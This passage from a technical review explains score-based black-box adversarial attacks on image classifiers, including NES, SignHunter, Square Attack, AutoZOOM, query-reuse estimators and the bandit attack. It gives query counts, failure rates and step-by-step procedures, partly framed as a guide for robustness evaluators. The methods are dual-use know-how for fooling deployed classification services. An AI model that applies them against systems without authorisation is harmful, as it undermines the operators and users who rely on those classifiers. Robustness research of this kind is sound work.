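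The sideways motion also uses up the perturbation limit slowly. In an $\ell_2$ attack with steps of $\epsilon/10$, ten steps in the same direction reach the limit, but steps nearly perpendicular to each other take about a hundred. If each step has a cosine of 0.014 with the true gradient, the hundred steps add up to a perturbation with a cosine of about 0.14. At 100 queries per step, this takes 10,000 queries.

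Successful NES attacks needed much less accuracy. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, they used an average of 1,735 queries, or about 17 steps and 867 pairs of opposite probes. If the gradient had stayed constant, pooling all these measurements would have given an estimate with a cosine of only about 0.06 to the true gradient. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, Ilyas and colleagues used 10 queries per step and needed 2,938 on average, and the same calculation gives 0.07. Both figures exclude failed attacks, 22.2% of images under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 34.4% under the $\ell_2$ limit, which presumably required more accuracy than the query budget allowed.

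The gradient changes as the attack alters the image, and with cross-entropy this change can help the attacker. For a classifier with two labels, the cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of the score gap multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct label. If the gap has a constant slope, the loss is fifty times steeper when that probability is 0.5 than when it is 0.99. Extrapolating from the slope at the original image can therefore greatly underestimate the rise in cross-entropy, which is why the condition on $\epsilon^*/\epsilon$ above uses the score gap.

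### Vulnerability and input dimension

The estimate gets worse as images get larger, but the loss also becomes more sensitive to small changes, so large images are not necessarily safer from score-based attacks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that for many networks, before training begins, the largest first-order rise in loss grows with $\sqrt d$.

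Their argument starts from a single neuron connected to all $d$ pixels. Networks usually start with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the signal from growing or shrinking from layer to layer. The typical weight, which is also the typical slope, is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. In an $\ell_\infty$ attack, each of the $d$ pixels contributes $\epsilon$ times its absolute slope, so the total is proportional to $\epsilon\, d/\sqrt d=\epsilon\sqrt d$. Goodfellow and his co-authors had predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they held the average slope fixed.

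For an $\ell_2$ attack, the same result requires a limit that grows with the image. Changing every pixel by $\epsilon_\infty$ produces a change of length $\epsilon_\infty\sqrt d$, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this as the $\ell_2$ limit. The length $\|g\|_2$ does not depend on $d$ in their theorem. Combining this with the cosine of the random-direction estimator, about $\sqrt{q/d}$, gives a first-order rise of

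$$\epsilon_\infty\sqrt d\;\cdot\|g\|_2\cdot\sqrt{\frac qd}=\epsilon_\infty\|g\|_2\sqrt q .$$

With a fixed number of directions, the attacker's gain does not depend on the dimension $d$ if the $\ell_2$ limit grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$. The estimate captures a smaller fraction of the possible rise on a larger image, but the possible rise is larger by the same factor. If the $\ell_2$ limit stays fixed, the gain shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

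The proof covers networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. The weights must be uncorrelated with one another and have zero mean and the standard initial variance. The theorems do not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which some connections skip layers, but the researchers expect the same principles to apply. Replacing strided convolutions with average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

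Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks of very similar structure on each size. After ordinary training, $\|g\|_1$ still rose linearly with image width, which is proportional to $\sqrt d$, and larger images were easier to attack. The attacks changed pixel values by at most 0.08% of their range, which is a much easier test of the first-order theory than a limit of 5% would be.

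Adversarial training with PGD weakened the relationship between gradient size and input dimension $d$, and strong enough training removed it, at about the point where ordinary accuracy began to fall. On such a network, the noise in the estimate still grows with $d$, but the gradient no longer grows to offset it. A query budget that works on a large undefended classifier can therefore be far too small for a robust one with the same input size.

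### Searching without a full gradient estimate

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, SignHunter, searches for the gradient's signs without estimating slopes one by one or averaging them. It starts with a guess at every sign and moves each pixel value by the full limit in the guessed direction. It then flips, in turn, all the signs, the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single coordinates. After each flip it queries the model and keeps the change unless the loss has fallen.

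For the gradient $(9,3,3,1)$, the correct signs are all positive. The starting signs $(+,+,-,-)$ raise the linearised loss by $8\epsilon$. Flipping all signs gives $-8\epsilon$ and flipping the first half gives $-16\epsilon$, so the search rejects both. Flipping the second half gives $16\epsilon$, the maximum. Starting from $(+,-,+,-)$ also gives $8\epsilon$, but the search then has to flip single coordinates and tries seven flips in total.

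On a linear loss, SignHunter can match FGSM with the true gradient in about $2d$ queries. In practice it stops as soon as the label changes. Under an $\ell_2$ limit on CIFAR-10, it failed on 21% of images and averaged 692 queries per success, while FGSM with the true signs failed on 32%. SignHunter can beat FGSM with the exact gradient because it compares losses at the full distance the perturbation limit allows, whereas the gradient gives only the slope at the original image.

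Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is simpler still. It changes almost every pixel value by the full amount allowed, up or down. At each step it chooses a square at a random position, picks one direction per colour channel for the whole square, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Each square initially covers 5% of the image, about 50 × 50 pixels on an ImageNet photograph, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Each step takes one query.

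The table gives the average number of queries per successful $\ell_\infty$ attack on ImageNet, with the failure rate in brackets. The NES results come from Ilyas and colleagues and the others from Andriushchenko and colleagues, so small differences in the models and images used may affect the comparison. All three attacks had a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
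|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 (22.2%) | 1,397 (10.4%) | 764 (10.5%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | **197 (0.3%)** | **73 (0.0%)** | **31 (0.0%)** |

The averages understate how many queries NES uses because they omit the images on which it used its whole budget and failed. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives about 3,570 queries per image for NES on Inception v3, 566 for SignHunter and 226 for Square Attack.

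These results are consistent with the limits on gradient estimation. If the loss were linear and its slopes followed a normal distribution without any spatial pattern, finding the best sign for each of $m$ blocks would give $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the maximum rise in loss, the same share as $m$ random directions give. The search attacks' advantage must therefore come from the shape of the loss further from the image, from patterns in how classifiers respond to images, or from both.

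An experiment on ResNet-50 suggests that both matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, gave each value its own random sign and started from random noise instead of stripes. This version had no spatial pattern, yet it averaged 393 queries, compared with 727 for the bandit attack, which uses prior knowledge of the gradient to estimate it. The version with squares, one sign per colour and stripes averaged 73. Most of this reduction came from the squares, since replacing only them with scattered pixels raised the average to 339.

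Under an $\ell_2$ limit the advantage is smaller. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, so with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 on MNIST it can change each pixel by only about 0.11. An attack that uses gradient magnitudes can concentrate its change where the classifier is most sensitive. Square Attack has an $\ell_2$ version that moves part of the perturbation from one square window to another. This version averaged 1,100 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 7.1% of images.

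### When precision is worth its queries

The condition $c\ge\epsilon^*/\epsilon$ implies that an attacker loses little by using a rough gradient estimate when the limit $\epsilon$ is large and any wrong label will do. Accuracy matters more when $\epsilon^*$ is close to $\epsilon$, as it is for many images on a robust classifier.

Some apparent successes of coarse attacks on robust models come from large query budgets. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 47.16%, close to the 45.71% that PGD reached with 20 steps and ten restarts, but they allowed 5,000 queries per image, more than the 3,073 needed to measure the slope along every input dimension once. Their attack on an ImageNet network trained to resist adversarial examples from other networks is better evidence that a coarse search can defeat a defence. With a perturbation limit of 0.0625,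 the attack raised the network's error rate from 26.73% to 40.61% after 20 queries and to 90.75% after 1,000.

Estimating a gradient more precisely doesn't help if the gradient is uninformative. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. They used an $\ell_2$ limit of 2, a setting in which gradient masking makes PGD ineffective. PGD with exact gradients and 100 random restarts left 59.8% robust accuracy, while one run of Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, left 16.7%. Avoiding gradients is not sufficient either, since SignHunter left 95.9%. If a search attack beats PGD by such a large margin, an evaluator should suspect that the gradients are uninformative before crediting the defence.

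An attacker may also want the smallest perturbation that works, instead of any perturbation within a limit. A more accurate gradient then helps directly, because on a linear loss a perturbation with cosine $c$ to the true gradient must be $1/c$ times as long as one along the gradient to raise the loss by the same amount. AutoZOOM, the attack by Tu and colleagues, therefore uses one direction ($q=1$) until it finds an adversarial example, then increases $q$ to make the perturbation smaller. On ImageNet the improvement levelled off at $q=4$. Using four directions only doubles the cosine, but it takes fewer queries per direction, since a one-sided estimate needs two queries per direction at $q=1$ and 1.25 at $q=4$.

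Tu and colleagues compared AutoZOOM with ZOO, an earlier attack that measures slopes one coordinate at a time. Both had to make Inception v3 assign a particular wrong label to each of 50 images, which is harder than causing just any error. AutoZOOM succeeded on every image and averaged 13,525 queries to its first success. ZOO succeeded on 76% and averaged 2.2 million queries, but its average distortion per pixel at first success was about a third of AutoZOOM's.

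The saving came partly from the coarse estimates and partly from compression. Both attacks searched a space with about 3,100 dimensions, 1.15% as many as the image. A single random direction in that space has a typical cosine of 0.018 with the part of the gradient that the space can represent. In the full 268,203 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.002, and AutoZOOM could not find an adversarial example within 200,000 queries.

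## Choosing probe directions and reusing past queries

An attacker who sees only scores and knows nothing about the gradient must still choose which directions to probe, how far to step along them, and whether to reuse old measurements. On a noise-free linear loss, no choice can raise the average cosine between the estimated and true gradients above about $\sqrt{q/d}$, and a bad choice can leave it far lower.

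### Four sets of directions

ZOO, the attack that AutoZOOM improved on, probes one input value at a time. If $e_i$ is the direction that shifts only the $i$-th value, the slope estimate is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(x+he_i,y)-L(x-he_i,y)}{2h}.$$

Measuring the slope along every coordinate takes $2d$ queries, or $d+1$ with one-sided differences, and leaves no sampling error. An attacker who stops after $q$ random coordinates knows only those $q$ slopes. The squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients then averages $q/d$, as it does for random perpendicular directions, but it varies more from draw to draw if a few coordinates hold most of the gradient. Stopping early works poorly for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because a sign step can only change the coordinates whose slopes the attacker has measured. With 100 coordinates of an ImageNet photograph, the step achieves on average 0.066% of the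 maximum first-order rise in loss, compared with 2.6% for 100 random directions if the slopes follow a normal distribution.

NES uses the random-direction estimator with Gaussian directions and two-sided differences. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses the same estimator with directions whose coordinates are randomly +1 or −1. Its usual formula divides the measured difference by each coordinate of $u$ instead of multiplying by it, but for these values the result is the same. Random signs have a practical advantage on services that accept 8-bit images. With $h=1/255$, each probe moves every pixel by one level (except pixels already at the end of their range), whereas rounding erases many of the small shifts in a Gaussian probe.

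Orthogonal directions are random but mutually perpendicular. Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, use one-sided differences along $q$ such directions of length 1 and multiply the sum by $d/q$, which makes the estimate correct on average. The attacker can generate the directions by applying a QR factorisation to a $d\times q$ matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which takes on the order of $dq^2$ operations. For 100 directions on an ImageNet photograph, that is about 1.5 billion operations, comparable with one pass through ResNet-50.

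The table compares the four on a CIFAR-10 photograph with a budget of 100 queries, assuming $h$ is small enough that curvature doesn't matter.

| Directions | Relative squared error | Cosine, 99 one-sided | Cosine, 50 two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates (ZOO) | $d/q-1$ | 0.180 | 0.128 |
| Gaussian (NES) | $(d+1)/q$ | 0.177 | 0.127 |
| Random signs (SPSA) | $(d-1)/q$ | 0.177 | 0.127 |
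| Orthogonal | $d/q-1$ | 0.180 | 0.128 |

The number of queries per direction affects the accuracy of the estimate far more than the distribution the directions are drawn from. For the same total number of queries, two-sided differences reduce the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient by almost 30%, so they are worth using only when the curvature error in one-sided differences would reduce it more. Orthogonal directions are worthwhile only when $q$ approaches $d$. Coordinate-wise probing is best when the attacker wants the whole gradient or is allowed to change only a few pixels.

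### The minimum-variance theorem

Ma and Huang asked which distribution of directions gives the smallest expected squared error. They consider directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated and share the same average square, which can be set to 1 here. The error then depends only on the average squared length of a single-direction estimate, which is the average of $(g\cdot u)^2\|u\|_2^2$. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

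$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)^2\|u\|_2^2\big]=d\,\|g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Cov}\big((g\cdot u)^2,\ \|u\|_2^2\big).$$

The covariance is zero if either factor is constant, which gives the theorem's two conditions: either every direction has the same length, $\|u\|_2^2=d$, or every direction has a projection of the same size on the gradient, $(g\cdot u)^2=\|g\|_2^2$. Random signs, points on a sphere and uniformly drawn coordinate directions scaled to length $\sqrt d$ all meet the first condition. Gaussian directions meet neither. Their length varies, and longer ones tend to have larger projections on the gradient, so the covariance is positive and equals $2\|g\|_2^2$. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ma and Huang point out that a distribution reaches the same error if it sometimes draws from a class that meets the first condition and sometimes from one that meets the second.

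They also state $d\,\|g\|_2^2$ as a lower bound for every distribution with uncorrelated coordinates. This is too strong, because the covariance can be negative if the directions depend on $g$. For example, if $g=(9,3,3,1)$, the absolute slopes add up to 16, and we can probe coordinate $i$ with probability $p_i=|g_i|/16$ along a direction of length $1/\sqrt{p_i}$. Steep coordinates then get short, frequent probes. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, as the theorem requires. Each estimate is 16 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and the estimates average to $g$. The expected squared error is $256-100=156$, about half of the minimum of $400-100=300$ that the bound implies.

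The bound does hold on average over all possible gradient directions, because the mean of $\|u\|_2^4$ is at least $d^2$. An attacker who knows nothing about $g$ therefore has no reason to use anything other than fixed-length directions, although Gaussian ones are almost as good.

### Directions aligned with an estimated gradient

The fixed-projection condition led Ma and Huang to a new scheme, directionally aligned perturbations. It starts with an ordinary random direction and changes only the component along the gradient, setting it to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. If $n$ is the unit vector along $g$ and $w$ is the part of the random direction perpendicular to it, the probe is $u=\pm n+w$. The estimate from this probe is

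$$(g\cdot u)\,u=g\pm\|g\|_2\,w .$$

The component along the gradient is exactly right, and all of the error lies in perpendicular directions.

Aligning directions with the gradient requires the gradient that the attacker is trying to find. Ma and Huang therefore use half of the directions for an ordinary estimate, align the other half with that estimate, and average the two results. They tested the scheme on two synthetic functions with 16 inputs, scoring only the coordinates with a noticeable slope. With the exact gradient, alignment consistently beat Gaussian directions and directions on a sphere, and the advantage was greatest when only one coordinate had a non-zero slope. With an estimated gradient on the quadratic function, alignment did better only with more than 32 directions. Measuring all 16 slopes separately would have taken fewer queries.

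The comparison on synthetic functions would have been a harder test if it had included random signs. For a single probe, random signs and perfectly aligned directions have the same expected squared error in every coordinate, $\|g\|_2^2-g_i^2$. If only one coordinate has a nonzero slope, both recover that slope exactly, and random signs do so without a preliminary estimate.

On large images the preliminary estimate is also too poor to be useful. Fifty random directions on an ImageNet photograph give an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is 0.018, so the next fifty would have a fixed projection on a vector almost perpendicular to the gradient. However, Ma and Huang report faster training when fine-tuning OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, with one ordinary and one aligned direction per step. Better alignment with the gradient can hardly explain this, because the aligned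 direction differs from an ordinary random one only in its component along the first probe. For an image attack, the scheme makes sense if a few slopes are much larger than the rest and the attacker already has a good estimate of them.

### Reusing earlier queries

An attack that takes 20 steps with 100 queries each has normally discarded 1,900 measurements by the time it computes its last gradient. If the image has barely changed, many of those measurements are still informative.

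Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, arrived at a way to keep them by translating the problem into reinforcement learning. There, a policy is a rule for choosing actions at random, and training adjusts the rule so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Suppose that an action is a probed image $x'=x+hu$ with Gaussian $u$, and that its reward is the loss. REINFORCE, a standard training method, estimates the gradient of the average reward as

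$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+hu_i,y)-b}{h}\,u_i .$$

The number $b$ is called the baseline. Because the directions average to zero, any $b$ chosen independently of them leaves the average of $\hat g$ unchanged, but the choice affects how noisy $\hat g$ is. Setting $b=L(x,y)$ gives the one-sided random-direction estimator.

For directions of fixed length, Qiu and colleagues prove that the best constant baseline is the average loss over the probed points. When the loss is curved, this average differs from $L(x,y)$, and with random signs it is higher by about $\tfrac12h^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the second derivatives along all coordinates. Subtracting $L(x,y)$ therefore leaves the same offset of $\tfrac12h\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ in every finite difference. An offset as large as $\|g\|_2$ doubles the squared noise. Subtracting the average removes the offset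 without a second query per direction, but it leaves the part of the curvature error that varies between directions, which a two-sided difference would also remove.

Their algorithm, ZoAR, combines this averaged baseline with a store of the queries from the last $N$ steps. At each step, it adds $q$ new queries, drops the oldest $q$ and estimates the gradient from all $Nq$. The store is small because it holds only the loss values and the random seeds that regenerate the directions. Qiu and colleagues attacked a convolutional network trained on MNIST and measured the average number of steps to the first success over five runs. They used two optimisers, ZO-AdaMM and R-AdaZO, which both smooth the estimates over time and adapt the step size for each coordinate.

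| Optimiser | Plain estimator | Averaged baseline only | ZoAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 | 3,260 | 1,100 |
| R-AdaZO | 2,330 | 1,240 | 856 |

The largest gain, 5.92-fold, is relative to the slowest method in the comparison. Switching the plain estimator from ZO-AdaMM to R-AdaZO gives a 2.8-fold gain, and adding ZoAR gives a further 2.72-fold gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute ZoAR's smaller gain here to the noise reduction already built into R-AdaZO. The averaged baseline alone roughly halves the number of steps under both optimisers. With very small probes and exact outputs, the baseline should have almost no effect, so curvature or numerical noise probably affected this test.

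Reusing old queries biases the gradient estimate because they were made at earlier points. Qiu and colleagues prove that ZoAR estimates the average gradient over the last $N$ points instead of the current gradient. Their error bound has a noise term that falls as $1/(Nq)$ and a bias term that grows with $N$ and the step size. Part of the bias comes from using one baseline for all stored queries. If the loss has risen by 0.05 since an old step and $h=0.01$, the shared baseline adds an offset of up to 5 to the slopes from that step. An implementation can avoid this by subtracting each step's own average loss.

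Rando and colleagues instead reuse a complete gradient. Their algorithm occasionally measures $g$ along all coordinates. Between these measurements, it probes $q$ orthogonal directions at both the old point and the current one, and uses the differences to correct the old gradient. It is designed for losses averaged over many data items, such as those used to find one perturbation that fools a classifier on many images. For a single image, if the gradient has changed by $\Delta$, the corrected gradient has an expected squared error of $(d/q-1)\|\Delta\|_2^2$. With fewer than $d/2$ directions, this exceeds $\|\Delta\|_2^2$, the error of using the old gradient unchanged. The correction can still help over many steps, because its errors cancel between steps while the error of an outdated gradient persists.

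Another option is to fit a statistical model to all past queries. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, use a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution over possible gradients. To minimise a function, their algorithm first chooses queries that reduce uncertainty about the gradient, then moves in the direction with the largest expected decrease, given that the function decreases. They report an average 5.4-fold speed-up over other methods in black-box attacks. However, this criterion can favour a direction that is less likely to decrease the function. A slope with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 leads to a decrease 98% of the time and scores 2.05, while a slope with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 scores 2.39 even though the function is as likely to rise as to fall. The method therefore depends heavily on the queries that reduce uncertainty before each move.

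### Adding curvature, and the limits of tests on MNIST

The same queries also contain information about curvature. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, estimate the matrix of second derivatives as

$$\hat H=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+hu_i,y)-b}{h^2}\,u_iu_i^{\top},$$

where $b$ is again the average of the measured losses. Their algorithm, ZoVH, replaces the estimated gradient with $(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat g$, which shortens the step along sharply curved directions. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. Gradient and curvature share the same queries, so the extra information costs computation but no further access to the model.

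In an MNIST attack averaged over ten runs, the plain method needed 1,629 steps, ZoAR 538 and ZoVH 403. ZoAR and ZoVH both stored four steps of queries. Using curvature thus let ZoVH finish in a quarter fewer steps than ZoAR, but the size of this saving is uncertain because the reported spreads are 113 steps for ZoAR and 76 for ZoVH. Without stored queries, ZoVH took 536 steps, about as many as ZoAR took with them.

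Both MNIST experiments were measured in steps, and every step takes at least one query. In the first, ZoAR therefore used at least 856 queries, more than the 785 needed to measure the complete gradient of an MNIST digit once. In the second, ZoVH took 403 steps, which would also exceed 785 queries if each step used just two. An attacker on ImageNet, however, has perhaps 10,000 queries and 150,528 unknown slopes, so they can't measure the complete gradient even once.

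Stored queries should help there too, although the initial estimate is much less accurate. If the gradient stays constant, keeping six steps of 100 directions raises the cosine from 0.34 to 0.66 on an MNIST digit, and from 0.026 to 0.063 on an ImageNet photograph. But the successful NES attacks on Inception v3 took only about 17 steps on average, so six steps would span about a third of the attack, and the gradient may change considerably in that time. Curvature is even harder to estimate, because the matrix $H$ has about 308,000 distinct entries for an MNIST digit and 11.3 billion for an ImageNet photograph. Even with exact outputs, the upper bound on ZoVH's squared curvature error grows roughly as $d^3$ when $h$ and $q$ stay fixed.

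Both methods also did well on synthetic functions. With 10,000 inputs, ZoAR was 8 times as fast as the plain method on two of them and 16 times as fast on another. The gain can therefore persist in higher dimensions, but an image classifier's loss may curve quite differently. An evaluator using either method on large images should compare it with the plain estimator at equal numbers of queries, and include Square Attack, which needs no gradient estimate.

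### Compressed sensing and sparse gradients

If a few coordinates hold most of the gradient, an attacker can search for them instead of measuring every coordinate. *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (Qiu and Tong, 2024) uses this idea in its estimator, GraCe. GraCe assumes that, at every point, some $s$ coordinates account for at least a fixed share of $\|g\|_2^2$.

GraCe finds a steep coordinate by shifting each coordinate by an amount that encodes its position. Suppose four coordinates have slopes $(0,0,5,0)$. Shifting all of them by $h$ changes the loss by $5h$, and shifting them by $h$, $2h$, $3h$ and $4h$ changes it by $15h$. The ratio of the two changes is 3, so two probes are enough to identify the third coordinate as the steep one. In a real gradient the other slopes are not zero, so GraCe splits the coordinates into random groups, gives each shift a random sign, and uses the ratio to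 discard most of a group at a time. When only a few candidates remain, it measures their slopes individually. It needs on the order of $s\log\log(d/s)$ queries per gradient, compared with $s\log(d/s)$ for the best earlier method.

On a synthetic function with 10,000 inputs, only ten of which mattered, GraCe came close to the minimum within 1,000 queries, while none of the twelve competing methods converged even with more than 5,000. In a more realistic test, the methods attacked the connection between two nodes in a 115-node network, a problem with 13,225 inputs. GraCe reduced the objective to 32.4% of its starting value, only slightly better than an older sparse method, which reached 33.8%. Random search, which doesn't assume sparsity, reached 41.3%. Two other sparse methods, ZORO and ZO-BCD, made almost no progress, so methods that assume sparsity can do much worse than random search.

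Whether image gradients are sparse enough is in dispute. Qiu and Tong cite high-resolution images as a reason to develop such methods, but their experiments do not include an image classifier. Ilyas and colleagues found no noticeable sparsity in the gradients of Inception v3. GraCe assumes something weaker than exact sparsity, so this finding does not rule it out. However, the proof of GraCe's guarantee requires the steepest slope in a group to be about 135 times the Euclidean length of the other slopes. If 100 slopes follow a normal distribution, the largest is only about 0.3 times the Euclidean length of the rest. GraCe may still work at ratios far below 135, but probably not at 0.3.

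An evaluator can check whether sparse methods suit a particular classifier by computing $g$ with backpropagation and sorting the coordinates by steepness. If the slopes are normally distributed, the steepest 1% of coordinates hold 8.5% of $\|g\|_2^2$ and the steepest 10% hold 44%. Sparse methods become attractive only if the measured shares are much higher. They also need precise classifier outputs, because GraCe divides one small difference by another and rounds the result to a whole number. Qiu and Tong list the assumption of noise-free outputs as a limitation.

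### Choosing the probe size

The best $h$ balances the curvature error, which grows with $h$, against errors in the outputs, which a small $h$ magnifies.

Suppose that a service rounds probabilities to three decimals, and the attacker uses one minus the probability of the correct label as the loss. Along some probe direction the exact loss after a shift of $t$ is

$$0.2127+0.4t+2t^2+10t^3,$$

so the true slope is 0.4. The table shows what the attacker would calculate from the rounded values. The last two columns give the error sources for the two-sided difference: at most $0.0005/h$ from rounding, and $10h^2$ from the cubic term, called truncation error.

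| $h$ | One-sided estimate | Two-sided estimate | Largest rounding error | Truncation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.00009 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.30 | 0.0017 | 0.9 |

The two-sided estimate is exact at $h=0.01$ partly by luck, since rounding alone could have moved it by 0.05. The sum of the two error limits is smallest near $h=0.03$, where it is 0.026. For one-sided differences the best $h$ is about 0.02, with a limit of 0.09. In this example, the second query per direction makes the slope much more accurate. For an ImageNet photograph with 100 directions, though, the error from sampling too few directions would still be far larger.

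The best two-sided $h$ varies with the cube root of the output error, so it shrinks more slowly than the error does. If the loss values were accurate to $10^{-6}$, 500 times better than here, the best $h$ would only fall to about 0.004. The input format also limits how small $h$ can be, because a service that stores images with 8 bits per value cannot represent a shift much below $1/255\approx0.004$.

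When a service adds fresh random noise to its scores, the number of directions also affects the choice. The error bound of Qiu and colleagues for the one-sided gradient estimate contains a noise term proportional to $\sigma^2/(qh^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and a curvature term proportional to $M^2h^2$, where $M$ limits the curvature. Their sum is smallest at about

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{M\sqrt q}} .$$

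Averaging more directions reduces the noise but not the systematic error from curvature, so the best $h$ gets smaller as $q$ grows. It halves when $q$ is sixteen times larger.

### Checking the estimator on a white-box copy

Nobody knows $M$ in advance, so an evaluator with the network's weights should measure the accuracy directly:

1. Take about 100 correctly classified images and compute $g$ for each by backpropagation, using the same loss and preprocessing as the attack. Switch off random layers such as dropout.
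2. Check $g$ itself. A two-sided difference along the unit vector $g/\|g\|_2$ should give a slope close to $\|g\|_2$ for some range of $h$. If it does not, a comparison with $g$ is meaningless until the cause is clear.
3. Run the estimator on the outputs exactly as an attacker would receive them, including any rounding, compression or added noise. Start with 100 directions and vary $h$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 in factors of about three.
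4. Plot the average cosine against $h$ and choose a value from the flat top of the curve.
5. Fix that $h$, vary $q$ from 10 to 10,000 and plot the cosine on logarithmic axes, next to $\sqrt{q/(q+d-1)}$ for random signs or $\sqrt{q/d}$ for orthogonal directions. Count directions, not queries.

For an ImageNet photograph and random signs, the expected cosine is 0.008 with 10 directions, 0.026 with 100, 0.081 with 1,000 and 0.25 with 10,000. With 100 directions, the average over 100 images should be within about 1% of the expected cosine.

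If the measured curve follows the theoretical one at small $q$ but levels off later, the estimator has a systematic error that averaging can't remove, most likely because $h$ is too large. A curve that runs below the theoretical one but parallel to it indicates output noise, which using more directions averages out. A cosine near zero at every $q$ often means the probes don't change the output, because either rounding hides the change or the loss is flat there.

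A curve clearly above the theoretical one also needs an explanation. With independent random signs, the formula holds for any gradient, so a better result means that the probes share some structure with the gradient. For example, the code may draw its noise at low resolution and enlarge it to image size, which gives neighbouring pixels the same sign.

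## Using prior knowledge of the gradient

The limit of $\sqrt{q/d}$ on the average cosine applies to an attacker who considers every direction of $g$ equally likely. Attackers on image classifiers know that some directions are more likely than others, because the gradient at one step of an attack resembles the gradient at the previous step, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, and networks trained to recognise the same objects have partly similar gradients. Such information, held before any query, is called a prior.

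### Similar steps and similar pixels

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much an ImageNet classifier's input gradient changes during an attack. They ran NES on 1,000 images and found that the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The gradients remained correlated even for $\ell_2$ steps of length 4.0, a typical limit for the whole perturbation.

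This does not give the attacker an estimate with a cosine of 0.9, because the attacker has only an estimate of the earlier gradient. If that estimate had a cosine of $c$ with the old gradient, its cosine with the new one is about $0.9c$, provided its errors are unrelated to the way the gradient changed. Fresh queries can then improve it. Two nearly perpendicular estimates with small cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ combine into one with a cosine of about $\sqrt{c_1^2+c_2^2}$, if the attacker scales them to the same length and weights each by its cosine. With $q$ new random directions at every step, the accuracy settles where

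$$c^2=(0.9c)^2+\frac qd,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\approx2.3\sqrt{\frac qd}.$$

With 50 directions on Inception v3, reusing old gradient estimates raises the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients from 0.014 to 0.031. Without the old estimates, the same accuracy would take about five times as many queries per step.

To test whether neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, Ilyas and colleagues divided each gradient into square tiles and replaced the slopes in each tile with their average, separately for each colour. Over 5,000 images, the tiled gradient had a relatively high cosine similarity to the original even when the tiles were large. With tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, the gradient for Inception v3 has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 unknown values instead of 268,203.

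### The bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues built both priors into an attack based on bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the payoff of that action. Here the action is a guess at the gradient's direction, and the payoff is the slope of the loss along it. The attack stores its current guess in a vector $v$ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length about 1. Scale $v+\tau u$ and $v-\tau u$ to length 1 and call the results $v_+$ and $v_-$. The constant $\tau$ sets how far the two candidates differ from the current guess.
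2. Query the model at $x+hv_+$ and $x+hv_-$.
3. Move the guess towards the candidate with the higher loss, where $a$ is a learning rate:

$$v\leftarrow v+a\,\frac{L(x+hv_+,y)-L(x+hv_-,y)}{\tau h}\,u .$$

4. Take one PGD step on the image, using $v$ in place of $g$.

For example, let $g=(9,3,3,1)$, $v=(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, $u=(0.5,-0.5,0.5,-0.5)$ and $\tau=1$. Before scaling, the candidates are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. The slope is 8.5 along the first and 2.8 along the second, so the guess moves towards $u$. If it moves by $0.2u$, it becomes $(0.6,0.4,0.6,0.4)$, and its cosine with $g$ rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

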